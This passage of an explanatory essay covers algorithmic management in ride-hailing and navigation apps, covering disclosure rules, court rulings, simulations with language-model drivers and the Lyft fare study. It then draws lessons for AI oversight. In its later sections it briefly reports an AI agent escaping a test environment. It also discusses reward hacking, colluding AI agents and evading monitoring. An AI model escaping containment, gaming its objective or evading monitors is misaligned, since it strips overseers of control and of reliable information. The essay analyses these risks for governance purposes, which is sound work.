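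The International Labour Organization, the UN agency that sets labour standards, has been working on global rules. In June 2025 its annual conference decided that these should be a convention with a non-binding recommendation, and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, so drivers would again depend on their own governments.

In the United States, courts can block such rules. In July 2026 a court issued an injunction against New York's law on deactivation, the removal of drivers from an app. Other cities that try to protect drivers from unfair deactivation are likely to face a similar challenge.

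### What an Amsterdam court ordered Uber and Ola to explain

European drivers already had some rights to an explanation under the GDPR. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on how far these rights went, in cases drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that also operated in the UK. Worker Info Exchange supported the drivers. A lower court had rejected many of the drivers' demands two years earlier.

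Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The appeal court found that the staff's role in those decisions was little more than symbolic, so the GDPR's rules on automated decisions applied. It also held that software for assigning trips and setting fares could affect drivers significantly, which matters for the pending Amsterdam legal action over dynamic pay. Ola had to explain, among other things, how it scored the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

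The companies objected that explanations would expose trade secrets and help people evade the companies' checks. The court accepted that they had an interest in secrecy, but not that this justified refusing to give any useful explanation. Drivers were entitled to know the main criteria behind a decision and the role each criterion played.

The drivers had won a right to reasons for the closure of their accounts, but they had to go back to court to enforce it. Later in 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the ruling.

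In February 2025, in a case about an Austrian credit score, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company can't satisfy the GDPR just by handing over a complex formula, since most people couldn't understand it. If the company claims that part of an explanation is a trade secret, it must show that part to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much to disclose. The Platform Work Directive similarly requires that courts be able to order platforms to produce confidential evidence and have ways to protect it.

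### Simulated drivers who read the rules

The directive is too new to show how human drivers will use these explanations. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, an October 2026 paper by Xinyu Wang and Andres Fielbaum of the University of Sydney, simulates how drivers might use them. Since the explanations have to be in plain language, a driver could give them to an AI assistant and ask what to do. Each simulated driver is therefore a language model instructed to maximise its own net income.

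The explanations concern rebalancing, which means moving idle cars to where passengers need them. The simulated platform offers a driver money to go to another zone. The driver can accept the offer, refuse it and stay put, or refuse it and drive somewhere else unpaid. Wang and Fielbaum tested two rules for deciding which offers to send:

- The reactive rule counts the requests each zone has lost since the last check. It sends idle drivers to cover them with as little travel as possible, starting with any who are already in the zone.
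- The forecasting rule predicts requests in the near future and plans moves to maximise the platform's expected commission minus what it pays drivers to move.

Suppose ten people near a theatre can't get a car at 10:30 p.m. A platform using the reactive rule may pay ten drivers to go there, even if the street will be empty when they arrive. With the forecasting rule, the platform sends them only if it predicts enough new passengers to cover the cost.

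The main simulation used 500 drivers, a map of Manhattan with 29 zones, and 52,461 requests based on taxi records from one Wednesday in March 2016. In one version, the drivers saw prices, demand and their own recent history. In the other, they also read six paragraphs describing the platform's rules without numbers or formulas, which is roughly what Article 9 requires. As a baseline, Wang and Fielbaum simulated the same day with obedient drivers, who accepted every trip and every offer and never moved on their own.

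| | Reactive rule | Forecasting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's daily profit with obedient drivers | $136,500 | $136,600 |
| Profit with self-interested drivers, rules hidden | $148,000 | $151,000 |
| Profit with self-interested drivers, rules disclosed | $142,600 | $151,300 |
| Offers refused, rules hidden | 78% | 81% |
| Offers refused, rules disclosed | 25% | 27% |
| Effect of disclosure on a driver's daily income | −$2.80 | +$4.70 |

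Disclosure made drivers far more cooperative under both rules, but it cost the platform 3.7% of its profit under the reactive rule. When the rules were hidden, about 930 times a day a driver turned down a paid move and then drove where the platform wanted them anyway. Once drivers had read the rules, they accepted the payment. The platform paid out $3,400 more a day and collected $2,000 less in commission.

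Almost half of the extra payments came after 8 p.m., when the reactive rule was sending cars to places that had been busy earlier in the evening. Drivers didn't benefit either, because their share of fares fell by about $4,600 a day, more than they gained from the offers. The forecasting rule produced few such wasteful offers for drivers to accept, so disclosing it cost nothing.

These figures may not apply to human drivers. Disclosure changed profits because the simulated drivers had refused so many offers beforehand, and there is no evidence that human drivers refuse 80% of offers that cover their costs. The result also depends on the language model. In a smaller simulation with ten drivers and three zones, disclosure under the reactive rule cut the platform's profit by 15% when a model called Jev made the decisions, but raised it by 48% when Claude Haiku 5.5 did. The Manhattan simulation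 used only Jev.

More importantly, the simulated drivers couldn't log off, had no memory beyond what each prompt told them, and couldn't talk to each other. So they couldn't create a shortage together, which is the kind of gaming platforms have most reason to fear. The simulated passengers also never changed their minds about a ride. The simulation is better evidence that disclosure can expose a badly designed rule than that disclosure is safe.

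Disclosure also raises a question of fairness between drivers. When only 100 of the 500 drivers had an AI assistant and the platform disclosed the reactive rule, those 100 earned about $7 a day more than they would have by obeying, while the other 400, who did obey, lost about $3. Under the forecasting rule, the assisted drivers gained $90 and the others also gained $3, because the assisted drivers mostly picked up passengers who would otherwise have gone without a car.

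### When Lyft showed drivers the passenger's fare

Real drivers have had more experience with disclosure of how each fare is divided. In February 2024 Lyft began showing some of its American drivers what the passenger had paid for each ride and how much of it went to outside fees, to Lyft and to the driver. Previously it had given them only weekly totals of what passengers paid. The directive makes platforms describe their rules, whereas Lyft gave drivers figures for each trip, which they can add up and check.

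*Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) studies the change using data on over 47 million rides in Los Angeles and two neighbouring markets. Lyft introduced it in Los Angeles about three months earlier than in the neighbouring markets, but it applied to drivers from outside the city as soon as they completed a trip there. The researchers could therefore compare drivers already under the new system with similar drivers who weren't yet. They also compared some drivers with their own records from a year earlier.

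Under the new system, drivers' weekly hours rose by between 8.6% and 33.3%, depending on the comparison, and their pay per hour rose by at least 18%. Lyft's revenue per hour from these drivers also rose, by at least 10.5%. After the change, app openings in Los Angeles rose by about 3% relative to neighbouring markets.

These impressive results don't measure the effect of disclosure alone, because Lyft also guaranteed drivers at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week, after outside fees. Li and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by looking at drivers who had received more than 70% in every earlier week, and so had no reason to expect the guarantee to raise their pay. These drivers' hours rose by 31%, compared with 42% for other drivers. This suggests that seeing the fare mattered, though even drivers who had always received more than 70% may have valued protection against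 a bad week.

The larger estimates are probably too high. Drivers joined the new system by completing a trip in Los Angeles, so all of them were working that week, while some drivers in the comparison group weren't working at all. The data also record hourly pay as zero in weeks without trips, so a driver who works in more weeks will appear to earn more per hour, even if no hour pays any better. The 8.6% rise in hours is more believable because it comes from a stricter comparison, which followed 1,335 regular Los Angeles drivers over two years.

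"Hours" here also means the time from accepting a trip to dropping the passenger off. It leaves out time spent waiting for a trip, which accounted for most of the fall in British drivers' pay. If Lyft's drivers waited longer as more of them came to work, these figures wouldn't show it.

Li and colleagues also looked for signs that drivers were using the new information strategically. The share of trips that began in busy areas rose by 17%, and the share at peak hours by 7%. Passengers of the affected drivers waited about 2% longer for pickup, and cancellations rose by 0.6%. The researchers suggest that drivers had become choosier, though pickups at peak hours may simply take longer. Surge pricing is meant to encourage drivers to go where demand is high, so doing so is hardly an abuse. But drivers became slightly more concentrated in some areas, which could leave passengers elsewhere with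 fewer cars.

Lyft supplied the data but didn't pay the researchers. They had to withhold some results on passenger demand to protect Lyft's confidential information, so outsiders can't fully check the claim that everyone gained.

### Gaming, trade secrets and vague answers

Drivers logged off together to trigger surge pricing even though platforms kept their rules secret. They would have learned little from a written explanation of the rules that left out the numbers, although it might help newcomers catch up.

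Article 20 of the directive could also make log-offs easier, because it requires platforms to give the people who work through them a private channel for contacting each other, which the platform may not monitor. Drivers at Reagan National used the parking lot for this. The risk of log-offs is a weak reason to oppose the channel, since it has honest uses, such as comparing pay, and drivers can already organise on WhatsApp. A platform worried about log-offs would do better to change the pricing rule that rewards them.

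The risk of gaming is more serious for fraud checks. If a platform tells all its drivers which signals it uses to detect fraud, dishonest drivers will avoid triggering them. But a driver who has lost an account needs to know what the platform thinks happened. The platform can give that driver the reasons for the decision and, if the driver disputes them, show the full list of signals to a judge.

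Trade secrets are a weaker objection to Article 9 itself. A competitor couldn't rebuild Uber's pricing from a statement that distance matters more than demand. But a driver couldn't do much with that statement either. Suppose two platforms truthfully say that pay depends mainly on time and distance, and less on how often a driver accepts trips. One pays drivers who accept everything 1% less, and the other pays them 10% less. Such a driver who would otherwise earn €600 a week would lose €6 on the first platform and €60 on the second, but the two explanations could be identical.

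The right to ask about a particular decision may help here, because a driver can ask why one trip paid €9 when a similar one paid €11. A regulator could also require platforms to state roughly how much each main parameter can change a driver's pay. That would give drivers information they could act on without revealing the formula.

Even a precise explanation only describes how the software is supposed to work. In 2015 Uber could have accurately described how it updated surge prices, and a bug would still have sent old prices to random customers. Finding such errors requires records of what the software did. Lyft's statements give each driver some of those records, and researchers could combine them as they did with data from access requests in the UK.

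The directive also requires each platform to give authorities and drivers' representatives, on request, the average income and weekly hours of people who regularly work through it. It doesn't say whether those hours include time spent waiting for a trip, so the figures could miss a rise in unpaid waiting.

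## How far do the lessons apply to AI systems with wider control?

A navigation app can only suggest a route. Newer systems advise engineers on a city's traffic lights, drive whole fleets of cars, or hand out tasks and money. They differ in who can overrule them and whether that person can do so before a decision takes effect.

### Who can overrule the software?

Google's Green Light project uses driving data from Google Maps to model a junction's traffic lights and recommend new timings. City engineers decide whether to adopt them. A Seattle engineer told CBS News that the city had shifted four seconds from a north-south street to an east-west one. By May 2025 the project covered 114 junctions in Boston and ran in 18 cities, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). Vancouver began a free trial in July 2026. It will run to the end of 2027,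 according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*.

Google's traffic-light software is designed only to reduce how often cars stop. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* reports that engineers in Manchester, England, often ignored its recommendations because they had timed their lights to help buses or keep commuters out of residential areas. Seattle reversed one change that brought no net benefit. Fremont slowed its lights to punish drivers for cutting through, and a program that minimises stops would probably recommend undoing that.

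City traffic simulators have even less direct power. Google's version lets planners "test drive" a change to the roads before they make it (White, 2026, *Smart moves*). Planners can ignore the result, though they may drop a plan that does badly in the simulator.

A robotaxi operator controls all of its cars, so it can coordinate them, which no navigation app does. Coppola, Hiermann and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Balanced and Staggered Routing in Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems*, simulated this in Manhattan using taxi records. The software spread cars over different routes and delayed some departures. When it controlled all the traffic, delays fell by up to 25% compared with selfish routing. Controlling 10% of the cars achieved a quarter of that reduction, and controlling half achieved three-quarters. Other drivers benefited too, even when the operator minimised only its own fleet's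 travel time.

These figures are upper limits, because the software was given every trip in advance. Its objective counts only time on the road. If a passenger waits three minutes at the kerb so that the ride takes one minute less, the total falls by a minute, but the passenger arrives two minutes later. A separate limit on arrival times keeps such waits from getting too long, but waits within that limit don't affect the total.

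Other ways of saving the operator money could harm the city. Plautz (2019), in *Study: Self-driving cars could increase urban congestion*, describes a model in which driverless cars circle the streets because that is cheaper than parking. The operator could tell the cars to stop, and a regulator could suspend the operator's permit, but other road users can do neither.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, have begun to allocate money and work. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its office, choosing the stock and setting the prices. An agent managing a software project can divide the work among other agents. The company running an agent can overrule it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how well its staff can oversee and intervene in what its agents do.

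With Green Light, an engineer must approve a change before it takes effect. With a fleet or an agent, a person often intervenes only after the system has acted, so somebody has to notice the problem first. The history of the apps is most relevant to this second kind of system.

### Side effects and loopholes

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes two problems that can arise when a designer gives a system the wrong objective. A negative side effect occurs when the objective covers only one task, so damage the system does to the rest of its environment doesn't affect its score. Reward hacking occurs when the system finds an easy way to score well that defeats the designer's purpose.

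Cut-through traffic is a side effect in this sense, because travel time doesn't measure the effect on people who live along the route. In the standard example, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase, and its owner can see which movement broke it. But one car on a side street does no noticeable harm, so an engineer who checked an app's routes one at a time could approve all of them and still miss their combined effect on Leonia.

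New York's lockouts resemble reward hacking, since they raised the utilisation rate without giving drivers more work. However, people at Uber and Lyft chose that loophole, so no algorithm had to discover it.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A prediction is performative when making it changes the outcome. Suppose an app forecasts that a shortcut will take *p* minutes. A low forecast attracts drivers, so the trip actually takes 24 − *p*/2 minutes. If the app first forecasts 8 minutes, the trip takes 20. The app then uses 20 as its next forecast, which deters drivers, and the trip takes 14. The next trips take 17 and 15.5 minutes, and the forecasts settle at 16, which matches the actual time. If drivers react twice as strongly, so that the trip takes 32 − *p* minutes, the forecasts alternate between 8 and 24 forever.

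Juan Perdomo and colleagues set out the general theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. The forecast of 16 minutes is stable in this sense. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error after accounting for people's reactions to its predictions. Retraining leads to a stable model only under certain conditions, including that the data isn't too sensitive to the predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same cycle of use, changed data and retraining.

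*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that Goodhart's law isn't quite the same thing. Nobody in the shortcut example is trying to influence the forecast.

The theory fits navigation apps well and explains why their advice can make traffic swing between two routes. But a forecast can be accurate even when traffic is terrible, so someone who judged an app by its errors could miss the problem. On Pigou's two roads, an app that forecasts an hour on the narrow road is exactly right once everybody is on it, although splitting the drivers between the two roads would save time.

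The theory describes drivers who log off together less well than the two-driver game does. The theory assumes that the data changes smoothly as the predictions change, and it doesn't model people's own aims, as *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains. But at Reagan National, more than a hundred drivers could disappear from the app within a minute because they wanted a higher fare.

### Systems that gain by changing people

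A system can also benefit from the changes it causes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by David Krueger and colleagues, describes a hypothetical recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by learning what users like or by making their tastes more predictable. The incentive to change users' tastes is hidden as long as the system doesn't act on it, but a change in the training method can lead the system to act on it.

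None of the traffic cases clearly shows a system learning to change people's behaviour to suit its objective. Google's forecasts affect the traffic its model later learns from, but there is no evidence that the model learned to make traffic easier to forecast. Uber's dynamic pay in the UK comes closer. If refusing trips cost drivers money, they might become more compliant, which would suit the platform, but the Oxford audit couldn't show that Uber penalises refusals.

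The danger seems greater for a robotaxi fleet, where one company both predicts arrival times and drives the cars. If the company scores its software on the accuracy of those predictions, the software could improve its score by choosing slow roads with predictable traffic, even though passengers would have worse journeys.

### Losing control gradually

In his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI will help people achieve goals they can measure much more than goals they can't. A police force might get better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime. Over time, measurable goals could shape more and more of society, until people no longer understood it well enough to correct its course.

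The utilisation rate in New York fits the first half of this argument but not the second, because the Taxi and Limousine Commission understood what had gone wrong and rewrote its formula. It did so slowly, but drivers and journalists could explain the problem in a sentence.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues take the idea further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that companies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation, so replacing people with AI would remove that pressure even if no AI system ever rebelled. For example, when Brazil ran short of drivers, Uber spent more money on attracting them. A robotaxi operator has no drivers who could quit over pay or log off to raise the fare at an airport.

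But ride-hailing platforms didn't replace their workers. Uber controlled much of what drivers saw and earned, yet it still relied on millions of them. Its history shows how software can weaken the position of workers who are still needed, but it isn't evidence about what happens when software makes them unnecessary.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sorts the dangers of many AI systems interacting into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Drivers swinging between two routes are an example of miscoordination. The lockouts that spread from Uber to Lyft show that two companies can make things worse by reacting to each other, and the log-offs at Reagan National were collusion. In each case, though, people or companies made the important choices at human speed.

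### Measuring people the objective leaves out

The most obvious lesson from the road cases is to measure what happens to people the system doesn't serve. Some of the data already exists. Google can detect hard braking from phones, and *Introducing Mobility AI* (Arora and Kuznetsov, 2025) reports that hard braking is strongly correlated with crashes. A map of hard braking might have shown that Baxter Street was dangerous before cars started crashing into people's gardens.

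The main reason for doubt, given in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), is that a complex environment contains too many things a system could damage for designers to penalise every kind of damage. A designer of route search in 2010, for example, was unlikely to list whether drivers could see over the top of a hill. The paper also describes inverse reward design, which treats the written objective as an incomplete guide to what the designer wanted. This avoids some side effects, but it still relies on guesses about what matters.

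A short list covering noise, crashes, waiting times and the number of homes on a street would have captured most of the complaints in these traffic cases, and people on the street reported the rest. An AI agent with access to a company's email, accounts and suppliers can cause many more kinds of harm, and the people affected may not know that an agent was involved. The advice from these cases is therefore sound for traffic lights and fleets, but much less complete for general-purpose agents.

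### Looking beyond the average

Averages can hide harm, as Uber's steady mean take rate in the UK did. In the robotaxi simulation, both the fleet and other drivers gained, but these gains are totals for two large groups, and individual passengers in either group could still lose.

When overseers look at many small groups, some will appear to do badly by chance. Suppose Green Light changed nothing at any of Boston's 114 junctions. A statistical test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time would still flag about six of them. A critic could publicise those six as evidence of harm, and an engineer could dismiss a junction that really is dangerous as another false alarm.

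Choosing the groups in advance and measuring the flagged junctions again would solve most of that. Privacy is a harder problem, because finding out whether poorer passengers pay more or wait longer requires linking trips to incomes.

Distributions also don't help with a disaster that hasn't happened yet. A year of trip records from before the Sydney siege would have contained no hostage crises. This matters more for advanced AI than for taxis, because the worst outcomes that safety researchers worry about have no past examples.

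### Expecting people to adapt

Residents filed false accident reports, drivers logged off together and platforms locked drivers out. Anyone who introduces an automated system should expect some of the people subject to it to learn how it works and use that knowledge.

Most people adapt very little. Few Uber passengers in Houston even waited for a surge to pass. Rules designed for the few who game a system, such as a freeze period for drivers who log off, can penalise everyone else.

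This objection counts for less when the participants are AI agents. Human drivers needed a parking lot, a flight schedule and some trust in each other, because each risked being the only one to log off. Two copies of the same model with the same information would probably make the same choice, so each would run little risk of acting alone, and they might never need to communicate.

Designers could let simulated agents look for loopholes before launch, though this can't show that none are left. The Manhattan simulation of drivers who read the platform's rules is a first step towards such testing, but the results of its smaller version depended on which language model made the decisions.

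### A speed limit that labs could game

AI companies are now debating a target for themselves that could be gamed in the same way. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Eight days later, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed limits on AI capability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree not to pass each limit until they could show that their safeguards were good enough.

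Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training, in which it learns from a very large body of text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave each word that actually came next (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). If every *p* is 1/10, the perplexity is 10. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

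Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but listed three drawbacks of this one in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. One is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as coding and get feedback. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index:

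| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

The other two drawbacks Kaplan raises concern how companies would respond. They could change their training at almost no cost to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

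*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a simple example of gaming. A developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give any word containing a Z a probability of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single such word in the test would make the model's perplexity infinite, the worst possible score. An auditor would spot that trick quickly, but might not be able to tell whether an unusual choice of training data was meant to game the measure.

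New York's ride-hailing platforms gamed their target in much the same way. But no AI company has yet operated under a perplexity cap, so the claim that companies would game one is only a prediction.

Pachocki also proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements, and acknowledged that perplexity leaves out progress after pretraining, so some of the criticism applies to a simpler plan than his. Larsen and colleagues support even the simpler plan, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect people would notice blatant gaming and improve the standard. That seems optimistic about timing, since New York's Commission took about six years to remove the reward for lockouts.

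A cap that developers can partly get around may still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied models whose developers publish their weights, the numbers that training produces. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did for the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75%. If that held for the leading companies under a cap, which Ivanov doesn't assume, the cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, gives some reason for caution by pointing out that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI's models improved greatly through later training.

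Kaplan would also measure a finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026) also favours tracking AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor the systems, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Companies would find it harder to game several measures at once than one, though each measure would give them a new target.

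### Outside data and the power to stop

Many of the towns and regulators in these cases lacked the data to understand a problem or the power to end it. Leonia had no authority over the roads it closed and couldn't prove what the apps had done. Tyrol had the authority to act and did so with little evidence about the effect on its villages. Bloomberg's reporters collected thousands of lockout screenshots but could only publish them.

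Some regulators can stop a robotaxi service. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged an injured pedestrian. The department said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The power to stop a system depends on data, because a regulator that sees only what the operator chooses to show may stop the wrong system or stop the right one too late.

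Stopping a system can also do harm once people rely on it, as the New Year fault in Uber's surge pricing suggests. A city can go back to its old traffic-light timings in minutes, but a robotaxi fleet that stopped in place would block the streets. Whoever has the power to stop a system therefore needs a safe state to put it in, and should test the shutdown before an emergency.

Outside access is harder to arrange for AI than for ride-hailing because the information itself can be dangerous. Uber's secrecy mostly protects its business, while an AI company's methods could help competitors build more powerful systems, which is what the oversight is meant to slow. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But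 the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Readers have to trust METR's judgement, although its report describes the kinds of evidence that are missing. They are still in a much better position than a driver looking at one fare. A regulator with access to the full version could check METR's reasoning without publishing the secrets, as European courts can with confidential evidence about pay algorithms.

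The power to stop remains mostly with the companies. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a test environment, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in November, Faisal reports. Both companies lost time in a race with competitors. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits would reduce that loss, but Constantin notes that it leaves out who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

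### Where the comparison breaks down

The apps could do very little by themselves. A navigation app ranked routes, but a driver still had to steer. Uber's software set prices and offered trips, but it couldn't open a bank account or rewrite its own code. Officials could have predicted most of what might go wrong, even if they didn't, because the apps could take only a few kinds of action. An AI agent with a computer can take far more kinds, so a regulator can't simply extend the list of harms from navigation and ride-hailing apps.

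Many of the harms were also easy to see once they happened; residents could photograph a queue of cars, for example. But if an AI agent makes a subtle error in a company's accounts, people outside the company have nothing similar to see. And a model used only inside the company that developed it may not affect any outsider until much later.

The apps also spread over about a decade, which was slow enough for people to respond and for one town to learn from complaints in another. Even so, the response often took years. A flaw in a new version of an AI model can reach all its users on the same day.

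The largest difference lies in whose decisions caused the harm. Engineers and managers chose what the platforms would optimise and could change it, so it matters which failures came from the software and which from the business:

| What went wrong | Did the software do what its owners wanted? | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Uber sent old surge prices to random customers | No, it had a bug | Better testing |
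| Fares rose fourfold during the Sydney siege | It followed its rule in a situation the rule didn't cover | A faster override |
| Apps sent traffic past people's homes | Yes, it found quick routes for drivers | Street rules, or a cost for using quiet streets |
| Platforms locked out drivers in New York | Yes, it limited what the platforms had to pay | A pay rule that counts locked-out time |
| Greyball hid cars from inspectors | Yes, Uber had built it to do that | Penalties and independent checks |

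Only the first two are failures from the owner's point of view. AI alignment, in the narrow sense of making a system do what its owner intends, would not have prevented the last three, and a more capable system might have locked drivers out more efficiently. These cases are better evidence about how companies use powerful software than about how AI systems might pursue their own aims.

For the same reason, these cases provide no evidence about whether an AI system would resist correction. People at Uber deliberately used Greyball to deceive inspectors. Google and Uber could also change their software when they decided to. The escape that led to OpenAI's pause suggests that AI companies can no longer take this ability entirely for granted.

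These simple systems took years to correct even though their harms were visible. Harms from more capable systems will probably take longer to find, since fewer people will be able to see them. Governments may not be slower to react, though, because a dangerous AI system would get more attention than a traffic jam in Leonia. The cases also aren't a random sample. People wrote about Leonia and Reagan National because something went wrong there, and nobody has counted the towns where navigation apps caused no trouble.
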